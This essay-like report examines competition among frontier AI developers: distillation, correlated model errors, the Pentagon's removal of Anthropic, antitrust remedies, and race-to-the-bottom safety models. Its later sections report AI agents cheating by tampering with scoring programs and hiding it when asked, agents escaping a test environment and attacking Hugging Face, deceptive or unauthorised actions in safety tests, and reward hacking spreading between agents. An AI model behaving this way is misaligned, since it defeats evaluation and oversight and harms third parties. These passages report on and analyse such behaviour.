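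It is unclear how much of a model's ability a rival can copy. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites an argument that distillation may let Chinese laboratories match test scores they could not have reached alone. It also gives two reasons why copying should work less well for the newest models. First, a student model that imitates a teacher's actions does badly on long tasks, because its first mistake may put it in a situation the teacher never showed it. Second, leading models reason at length before answering, and that reasoning would be more useful to a copier than the answer. Hiding it makes distillation more expensive without affecting ordinary customers.

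Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a rival's model, could partly explain how followers catch up cheaply, as Goldstein and Salib describe. It would also make the followers less independent than they look. A firm that relies on it may copy the rival model's mistakes, and would fall behind if the rival stopped selling access or left the market.

### Shared mistakes

Having two suppliers can protect a customer from a price rise even if their models make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes matter more when one model checks another's work, or when employers use different models in the hope of not all rejecting the same people.

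*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on the first leaderboard and 60 percent on the second. Choosing among the wrong answers at random would have given 13 and 33 percent. After allowing for accuracy and other features, coming from the same company raised a pair's rate of agreement by only about seven percentage points on the first leaderboard and two on the second. More accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer, even when they came from different companies.

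The researchers also had 20 models rate 1,800 résumé-job pairs. If 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants and judged independently, an applicant would have a 0.3 percent chance of getting no interview. When each simulated employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview, although some of them may have been unsuitable for the job.

Random guessing is too weak a baseline for judging how often models fail together, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by checking how often other models give the same wrong answer, and still finds that differences in how two models were made help predict how often they fail together.

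Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that adjusts for accuracy, since two very good models will agree often simply by being right. If a is the observed rate of agreement and e is the rate expected from independent models of the same accuracy, their similarity is

(a − e)/(1 − e).

For example, two independent models that each get 80 percent of four-option questions right would both be right on 64 percent and choose the same wrong answer on 1.3 percent, so e is 0.653. If they actually agree on 80 percent of the questions, their similarity is 0.42. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also reflects the models' confidence.

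Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. The models' similarity rose with accuracy on both sets of questions. Harder questions explained little of the increase. The study does not show what caused the increase, and it used only multiple-choice questions.

More recent models also seem to make more similar choices. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) asked 18 model set-ups from 11 companies to pick out sentences in 120 web documents. Agreement between pairs of models was 0.056 for models from 2024 and 0.178 for those from 2026, compared with 0.040 between human readers. Picking a sentence that readers would not have highlighted is hardly an error, but models from different companies still made similar choices.

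Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts shared mistakes into a number of independent votes. If n models have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they are worth

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent voters. Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39 when judging whether one sentence followed from another, so they were worth 2.2 votes. However many similar models joined the panel, the total could not exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6. Human judges scored 5.8 by the same measure. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where Kohli would have expected fewer than one if they had voted independently. Some of these may not be mistakes, because the "correct" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and people often disagreed. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, got a similar result, with 21 set-ups worth about 2.6 votes.

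A high correlation can also be misleading. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. It defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so errors can correlate simply because every model faces the same outcomes. Two forecasters whose independent guesses averaged 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 points, would have errors correlated at 0.86 if half the events happened. The reported correlations are therefore weak evidence of whether the models think alike.

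Comparing models in pairs can understate how often all of them fail on the same question. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 problems (5.2 percent), while the correlations between pairs predicted about 2.3 percent. Seventeen is a small number, and an error in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail. Where the failures were real, switching to another of these providers would not have helped.

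Using models from different families makes their errors less correlated, but reduces shared mistakes by less than the fall in correlation suggests. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of open-weight models judge the same claims, and read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with a different way of reading the judgements it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

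If each model wrongly accepts a fraction p of false claims, both accept the same one with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If each model is wrong 20 percent of the time, reducing the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the probability that both are wrong from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but reducing each model's error rate to 15 percent lowers it to 6.8 percent. A buyer looking for a second model to check the first may therefore gain more from a more accurate model than from one made by a different company.

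## Using these tools to keep several frontier AI developers

The US military's purchases are the closest thing so far to a test of whether a large buyer can keep several frontier AI developers available. In July 2025, the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI (Albon 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Less than eight months later, the department, whose classified work depended on Anthropic, ordered the company's removal from all department systems.

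### Four contracts and one working supplier

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and it was the first frontier developer's model on the military's classified networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later called it a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). GenAI.mil, the department's website for unclassified AI, also opened with one supplier, offering Google's Gemini from December 2025. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were added only on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*), 13 months after the contracts.

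After signing, a developer still had to pass security checks and connect its model to software that troops already used. Anthropic's vetting for top-secret work took 18 months, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Cloud companies and the Pentagon also tested each new version of Claude before anyone could use it in operations.

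### The quarrel over limits on use

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions on military use with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two, which ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose targets without human involvement, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

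The Pentagon replied that a private company should not be able to veto military decisions. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the two sides disagreed more about who could forbid such uses than about what the military planned to do. Michael also warned in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during an operation.

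On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions or designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Together, the threats treated the company as both indispensable and dangerous. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors, but none of them was yet doing the classified work. If a second supplier had already been doing it, he could have let the contract end and lost little.

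Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Anthropic still had to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The formal designation followed in early March, with an order to remove Claude from all the department's systems within 180 days.

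### Conflicting reports about the move

The 180 days ended on 1 September. On 10 September, Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The Maven Smart System, a platform from the data company Palantir that the military uses to choose targets, had switched months earlier. He added that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster than both.

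Michael was responsible for the move, so he had reason to describe it favourably. In late October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the military had found an adequate replacement, and cited press reports that it was struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. But those reports date from March, when the move had barely begun, so they are weak evidence against Michael's figure for September. It is harder to know whether the new models do the work as well. One official told Vincent that Claude at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed features missing from GenAI.mil, such as the ability to build agents, which a better model would not fix.

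The department probably has more working suppliers for classified tasks now than when it held four contracts, since both ChatGPT and Grok have run on Maven. The dispute gave the department a reason to connect them, which the contracts had not done. But Palantir owns Maven and licenses it to the military, so a fault in Maven or a disagreement with Palantir could cut off several developers' models at once.

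### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had used two different laws to exclude Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. She also found that the law before her did not let Hegseth bar contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. Lin thought a real fear of sabotage was hard to reconcile with officials' continued negotiations after the designation, including Michael's message to Amodei on 4 March that "we are very close here".

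On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law, by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and the two sides had disagreed over whether the contract allowed its use in a military operation abroad. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

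The rulings rest partly on different risks. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see, change or switch off a model once the military had installed it, which answers the charge of sabotage. A model can still refuse a request because of its training, without anyone at the company touching it. But the example that officials cited most often in California was weak evidence of this second risk, because it involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had used the ordinary commercial version of Claude instead of the one made for national security work.

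Lin's ruling remains in effect, but so does the other designation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every contractor, according to Reuters' *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding* (2026). The case was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that had favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

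The government was also divided. The Pentagon reaffirmed its blacklist of Anthropic in September after remarks by the commerce secretary (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Meanwhile, according to press reports that Lin cited, NASA and the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

### What a large buyer can give and take away

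Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Even $2 billion would be ten times the ceiling of its Pentagon contract. The Pentagon could do more harm than its own spending would suggest because Hegseth told the thousands of companies that sell to the military to avoid Anthropic too. But Anthropic had other customers, as General Electric and AMD had before it, and in late 2026 it was still among the three firms with the strongest public models.

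The technology trade association CCIA argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling broadens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Other developers that fear being labelled a supply-chain risk might avoid defence work, which would leave the Pentagon with fewer suppliers, or accept any terms it offers, which would keep them available but make their terms more alike.

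Keeping a developer in business takes far more money than the Pentagon has offered. Anthropic's two-year contract was worth at most $100 million a year. In Goldstein and Salib's rough figures, a developer spends $1 billion on training and $5 billion on answering questions, and earns $10 billion. If it does this every year, half of its revenue goes to answering questions, so each dollar of government orders leaves about 50 cents towards training the next model.

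| Government orders per year | Share of $6 billion in spending | Share of a $1 billion training run, after the cost of serving the orders |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million (one contract at its ceiling) | 1.7 percent | 5 percent |
| $400 million (all four contracts given to one firm) | 6.7 percent | 20 percent |
| $2 billion | 33 percent | 100 percent |

These shares are probably too high, because the figures leave out salaries and experiments, and training costs have been rising. If training costs $10 billion, one contract pays for half a percent of it. Customers paid over $37 billion for access to AI models in 2025, according to *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026). The four Pentagon contracts together come to about 1 percent of that per year. Military orders could therefore help a developer through a bad quarter or pay for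 a version of its model that runs on classified networks. For its purchases to determine whether a developer stays at the frontier, the government would have to buy about twenty times as much from it as one of these contracts allows.

### Mergers and cloud partnerships

In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Corrigan (2025) urges American officials to act before a few large technology companies become entrenched in the AI market. The tools he lists include antitrust enforcement. He worries that companies controlling computing power, data, models and distribution can decide which newcomers succeed. He also warns of a "digital monoculture", in which a few developers build nearly identical systems with the same weaknesses.

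Reviewing mergers and partnerships would address common ownership, such as a cloud company's stakes in the developers it supplies. It would not reduce training costs, and it could make them harder to meet because developers get much of their money from these partners. Amazon and Nvidia, for example, joined a funding round for OpenAI that was 550 times the size of a Pentagon contract. Corrigan himself notes that competition encourages innovation only up to a point, because very thin profits leave firms with less to spend on research.

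SpaceX, which owns xAI, illustrates the difficulty. In May 2026, Ramzanali and Wheeler wrote that SpaceX had signalled it would probably buy Cursor, a coding tool that lets programmers choose among several developers' models. If SpaceX owned both, Cursor would have a reason to steer its users towards Grok, xAI's model. But xAI has the least secure position of the American frontier developers, and Cursor's customers could bring it the revenue it needs to stay at the frontier. Blocking the purchase might therefore preserve choice among coding tools but leave the market with one fewer frontier developer. Approving it on condition that Cursor keeps offering rival models on equal terms would avoid this trade-off, but someone would have to check for years that the terms were equal.

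### Access to computing power

The first of Corrigan's three goals is more competition among the companies that supply computing power. A regulator might pursue it by making cloud companies rent to every developer on the same terms, including developers whose models compete with the cloud company's own. This is an access mandate like those for telephone lines, and it would help most where a developer rents from a rival.

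A shortage of chips weakens the case for equal access. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 advanced chips and four developers each want 50,000. Equal access gives each of them 25,000. If a frontier training run needs 40,000, none of them can do one, whereas giving 50,000 each to two developers would let both go ahead. Equal access also wouldn't remove the earlier bottlenecks, since Nvidia would still design most of the chips and TSMC would still make them. It would be more useful once chips were plentiful and the remaining obstacle was a cloud company's wish to favour its own model.

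### Windsurf and customers who also compete

Developers can cut off customers, as the Pentagon cut off a supplier. In mid-2025, Anthropic cut most of the Claude access it sold to Windsurf, a popular coding tool, after reports that OpenAI might buy the company. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a business becoming tied to a rival. OpenAI never completed the purchase. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive that July, and another coding company, Cognition, bought what remained.

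Ramzanali and former Federal Communications Commission chair Wheeler want Congress or state legislatures to pass rules for AI developers like those for telephone companies and railways. A model's developer could not refuse customers because they compete with it, give its own applications better prices or faster service, or use customers' data to copy their products. Europe's Digital Markets Act already bans similar conduct by large platforms, but the European Commission has decided not to extend it to generative AI.

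Anthropic's decision is easier to defend than it first appears. A developer might reasonably hesitate to send a competitor's subsidiary answers it could train on. When computing power is short, serving one customer means turning away another, and a regulator would struggle to tell whether a developer refused a customer to ration capacity or to retaliate. But these reasons apply more to some customers than others. A medical start-up that has no plans to train a model poses little risk of copying, even if the developer supplying it sells a competing medical tool.

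The proposed rule would protect companies that build on frontier models, but it would not add a frontier developer and might slightly discourage companies from becoming one. A coding company that can always buy Claude or ChatGPT on fair terms has less reason to train its own model, just as telephone companies with cheap access to a rival's lines had less reason to lay cable. But without the rule, a customer can protect itself only by being ready to switch among the three leading developers, all of which also sell applications.

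### Public funding and open-weight models

Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop, maintain and oversee parts of the military's AI, especially the systems that hold its data. They accept that this would be expensive, and inefficient at first. But if the Pentagon owned the data and connections inside Maven, it could replace a model, or Palantir, with much less work. They would still have the government buy commercial technology, and do not propose that it train a frontier model.

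Public money for computing has so far been aimed at researchers. A federal task force's 2023 plan for a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics and small firms shared access to computers and data, estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. That is about $430 million a year for the whole country, or 7 percent of the yearly spending of the developer in the example above. That amount could pay to train many people and support some smaller models, but it could not support a fourth or fifth firm at the frontier.

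Once users have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot withdraw it or raise its price. The Republican chairs of two House committees called in November 2026 for the United States to build up its own open models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. Such models are hard to fund because anyone can run a downloaded model and sell the service, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing and leaves little to recover the cost of training. An open model also needs successors. The Pentagon's copy of Claude would have kept working after a break with Anthropic, but it would have fallen behind newer models within months, as would an open model whose developer stopped developing new ones.

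A government could buy that continuity by paying a developer to publish each new version. At $1 billion per training run, this would cost ten times as much per year as one Pentagon contract, but every agency and company could use the published versions.

### When the government removes a supplier

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A June executive order had set up a voluntary process for giving the government early access to new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare analysis published that October, argued that the government was in practice deciding which models companies could release.

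For 19 days, a customer that needed a top model from one of the three leading developers could choose between only two of them. Whatever the security reasons for the order, it exposed a dependence on one government that market shares do not measure. All three developers are American, so the US government can restrict them all at once, and adding another American developer would not remove that risk.

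Chinese open-weight models are the main alternative outside the US government's control, and the two House chairs want to narrow their use. Their report says that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor are among the American companies that have adopted these models because they are cheap, good and easy to customise. It calls the trend a security risk and recommends barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A ban would not change how many developers have the strongest models, but contractors would lose some of their cheapest options and could pay more. American developers of open models might gain those customers, which would help them pay for training.

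The chairs argue for acting early because removing the models later would take years. The Pentagon's experience somewhat supports the principle but suggests that removal takes less time. By Michael's account, the Pentagon moved about nine tenths of its classified work away from Claude in just over six months. However, it was one organisation acting under a direct order, and it already had contracts with three other developers.

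## Whether several frontier AI developers are safer than one

Most reasons for keeping several suppliers concern price, supply or dependence on one firm's decisions. Frontier AI also raises fears of catastrophe. A model might escape its developer's control, a hostile state might steal it, or a small group might use it to seize power. Having more developers could reduce one of these dangers while increasing another.

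### What rivals can prevent

Some people have proposed a single project for all Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from the research organisation Forethought, tentatively concludes that merging the work would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

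A developer with competitors has to sell good models or lose customers, while a sole project could keep its best model to itself and sell the public a weaker one. A law could require the project to share its models with many companies and stay out of politics, but Forethought asks what would make it obey once it had enormous power.

Tom Davidson and colleagues examined the extreme case in Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. A coup today needs many helpers, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Leaders could replace these people with AI systems that obey only the leaders. The head of an AI project could also give a model a secret loyalty that testers miss, or keep exclusive use of a model far better than any other at planning and hacking. Rival developers help most against secret loyalties and exclusive use, because they employ experts who might find a hidden loyalty and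 they have comparable models of their own. They help less against a government that wants obedient AI, because the government can buy from whichever developer agrees, as the Pentagon did after its dispute with Anthropic.

Rivals can also find each other's mistakes. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). Konwinski (*Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*) argues that safety comes from correcting errors, which requires many researchers with access to the best systems. He wants a research commons with public and private funding, though he accepts that it could not match the largest developers' budgets.

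Frazier (2026), in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, expects customers to reward safer models if they can compare how safe the models are. That is plausible for harms that customers suffer themselves, such as an agent deleting their files. It is less plausible for a catastrophe that would affect everyone, because a company that pays more for a safer model gets only a tiny part of the benefit. Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, concedes that having more developers may make theft and loss of control more likely. He prefers that risk to what he considers the certain harm of a stagnant market.

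### What extra developers can cause

An air force with two types of engine is grounded only if both fail. A catastrophe that any one developer could cause works the other way. If each of n developers has an independent chance p of causing one in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each developer independently has a 1 percent chance of failure, the chance that at least one fails is about 3 percent with three developers and almost 5 percent with five. Shared flaws lower this chance because failures then tend to happen together, but they also make it less likely that a sound model will be left to help.

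This calculation assumes that a merged project would be as careful as the average developer it replaced. Suppose two developers each have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a third has a 2 percent chance. Their combined risk is about 2.2 percent. Merging them would cut the risk to 0.1 percent if the new project adopted the careful developers' methods, but only to 2 percent if the careless developer ran it.

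Having more developers can also raise the risk of theft, since a thief needs to break into only one. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more help from the government. But Forethought points out that it would also be a more tempting target, and that a very large project might have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones. Forethought thinks a merged project's models would be harder to steal, but that China would try harder to steal them.

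A single Western project could slow down without another Western developer overtaking it, though China might still overtake it. Pooling chips could give the United States a longer lead and more time to be careful, or it could prompt China to merge its own developers and speed up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race between the two countries would also encourage secrecy and make it harder for them to cooperate on safety research. A project run jointly by several governments, the subject of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), would avoid this race if both the United States and China joined.

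### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition could make AI developers careless. In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so choosing more safety lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

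Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes disaster more likely by ε, at an expected cost of ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

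s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if this exceeds 1. With more teams in the race, each is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about the danger of its own AI.

If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks, choosing s = c/(en − e + 1). If everyone knows everyone's capability, the best team always wins, and it can afford to be only as safe as its lead allows. With a lead of Δ over the second team, it chooses s = Δ/e, so a close race is the most dangerous. The formulas give these probabilities of disaster, in percent, when e is 1 and μ is 2:

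| Teams | No capabilities known | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 33 | 42 |
| 3 | 33 | 50 | 53 |
| 5 | 60 | 67 | 67 |

In the model, danger usually rises with the number of teams and with how much they know about their own and each other's capability. An exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With enmity between teams (e) at 0.5 and the relative importance of capability (μ) at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk of disaster from 3.0 to 1.3 percent, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

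In the model, a team with no rival loses nothing by choosing full safety, and full safety removes all danger, so a single team would never cause a disaster. This result follows from the assumptions, so it is not evidence that a real monopoly would be careful or competent. The model also leaves out coups, regulators and agreements between teams, and it assumes that safety never makes a product more attractive. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another assumption, that a disaster hurts every team equally.

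### Later models of the race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Moniz Pereira and colleagues, 2019) shifts the risk to the careless developer. Developers choose between safe and unsafe work at every step, and one that chooses unsafe work may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has gained. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds the chance that customers find out about unsafe work and refuse to buy the product. Both changes give developers a selfish reason for caution. They describe an embarrassing security failure better than a loss of control that harms everyone.

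*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, developers choose how much computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. Going slower gives safety researchers more time to learn before each dangerous stage, but it also prolongs each stage.

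In Gan's main example, three racing developers get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance is 53 percent with two racing developers and 81 percent with four or five. If all three developers follow a common limit on research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6 percent. If only one of the three slows to that limit, its rivals slow somewhat, but the chance is still 57 percent.

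Gan measures danger by the cumulative hazard H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), where e here is the mathematical constant 2.718. A racing developer accepts a month's delay only if it lowers H by at least 0.083. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough, because that matches the monthly cost of waiting for profits. With three developers, each counts only a third of the danger it creates, which triples the threshold to 0.0075. Almost all of the remaining gap between 0.0075 and 0.083 comes from the fear of losing the market to a rival.

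These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The 75 percent is an input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the commercial incentive so that three developers would race at the assumed speed. If the starting risk is 25 percent instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, a much smaller gain. The result also depends on safety researchers using the extra time well. If they learned nothing, delay would only increase the risk.

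Gan concludes that if all developers published every discovery at once, none could get ahead and they would slow to the coordinated pace. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' earlier model, but in that model teams learn how capable their rivals are without being able to copy them. They therefore know exactly how close the race is, whereas publishing discoveries ends the race by making rivals equally capable. Gan admits that real publications come late, leave things out and also reach foreign competitors.

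### The average, the best or the worst developer

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, shows how differently developers' models behave. One of its tests, covering 20 models and 25 scenarios, counts how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

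Much of this variation is between models from the same developer. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0 percent of runs, so Google's models differ more from each other than its best model differs from OpenAI's. The estimates are also imprecise, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. On another of the tracker's tests, which hides malicious instructions in material an agent reads, the newest Gemini models were among the strongest. A buyer therefore can't pick one developer as the safest for every purpose.

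A model can also do well on one test and seriously misbehave elsewhere. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). That month, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) described a British evaluation in which both companies' agents took unauthorised actions online.

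Everyday harms depend on the average safety of the models, weighted by how much people use each one. If 90 percent of tasks went to a model that cheats 0.8 percent of the time and 10 percent to one that cheats 50.9 percent of the time, the average would be 5.8 percent, and the second model would do nearly nine tenths of the cheating. Customers could remove most of this harm by switching to the first model. The safest developer matters when others can use its model to check their own work or defend themselves. For a catastrophe that one developer could cause alone, the least safe developer matters most, and a careful competitor provides little protection unless it replaces the careless one. In the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe, only the winner's safety counts, and the winner may be neither the safest developer nor the least safe.

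A badly behaved agent may also make other agents behave worse. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one. If agents from different developers work together, one developer's cheating model could therefore lead other developers' models to cheat.

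### Separate companies, shared safety work

Developers could stay independent and still test each other's models, report accidents to one another or agree to pause when a model proves dangerous. American antitrust law doesn't treat all of these the same way. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without considering their benefits. They judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

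Felstead, a lawyer, thinks most joint testing and sharing of accident reports would survive an antitrust challenge, but that an agreement to pause is riskier because it restricts output. He assesses four versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a dangerous result at one developer leads the others to pause similar work. Developers that pause voluntarily and without an agreement face little legal risk, while a contract to pause carries considerable risk. Separate promises to one outside auditor might be easier to defend but could still count as coordination. Obeying a law that required the pause would not violate antitrust rules.

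Developers may avoid even lawful cooperation if they cannot predict how a court will judge it. The antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. A developer can ask the Department of Justice whether it would object to a plan, but the department may decline to answer, and private parties can sue anyway. Felstead suggests an exemption for sharing information about AI risks, modelled on a 2015 cybersecurity law. He also proposes amending a law on joint research to allow pauses with clear safety triggers, time limits and outside review. Without these conditions, competitors could call an agreement to protect their profits a safety pause.

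On 29 September 2026, the heads of five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta) and of the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an attempt at shared safety work. According to Gan, each company promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of AI development. The companies will also meet regularly to set standards, which may raise antitrust concerns.

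In Gan's model, raising every developer's safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 54 percent, because developers respond by racing harder. Adding a common limit on speed lowers it to 4 percent. Agreeing on such a limit is also the form of cooperation with the greatest legal risk, so a law is a better route than a private contract. Shared tests are also a risk, because every developer that relies on them will miss the same dangers.

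Forethought suggests two other compromises. One would require a central body's approval to train any much more capable model. In the other, a central project would train the models and let several private companies adapt and sell versions nearly as good as its best.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Many of the disagreements are about facts. Nobody knows whether China would speed up in response to a Western merger, whether a government could protect several developers from theft, or whether regulation could restrain a race between them. Forethought's researchers say different answers could change their minds. They also put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent, compared with 75 percent in Gan's main example. That difference alone could lead people with the same values to disagree about a merger.

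Better evidence would not settle how to weigh the possible outcomes against each other. Suppose a merger would lower the chance of losing control of AI from 10 to 8 percent but raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 2 to 5 percent. Someone who thinks the two outcomes equally bad should oppose the merger, while someone who thinks losing control is twice as bad should support it. People also differ over how much present benefit to give up for safety. Frazier counts the deaths that new technology would have prevented as a harm of delay, whereas Gan leaves out customers' benefits when calculating the best common pace.

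In 2026, Anthropic adopted a policy that could secretly worsen its model's answers to users who seemed to be training a competing AI, then reversed it after criticism. Konwinski objects that the company assumed the decision was its to make, and he would object even if it had decided well.
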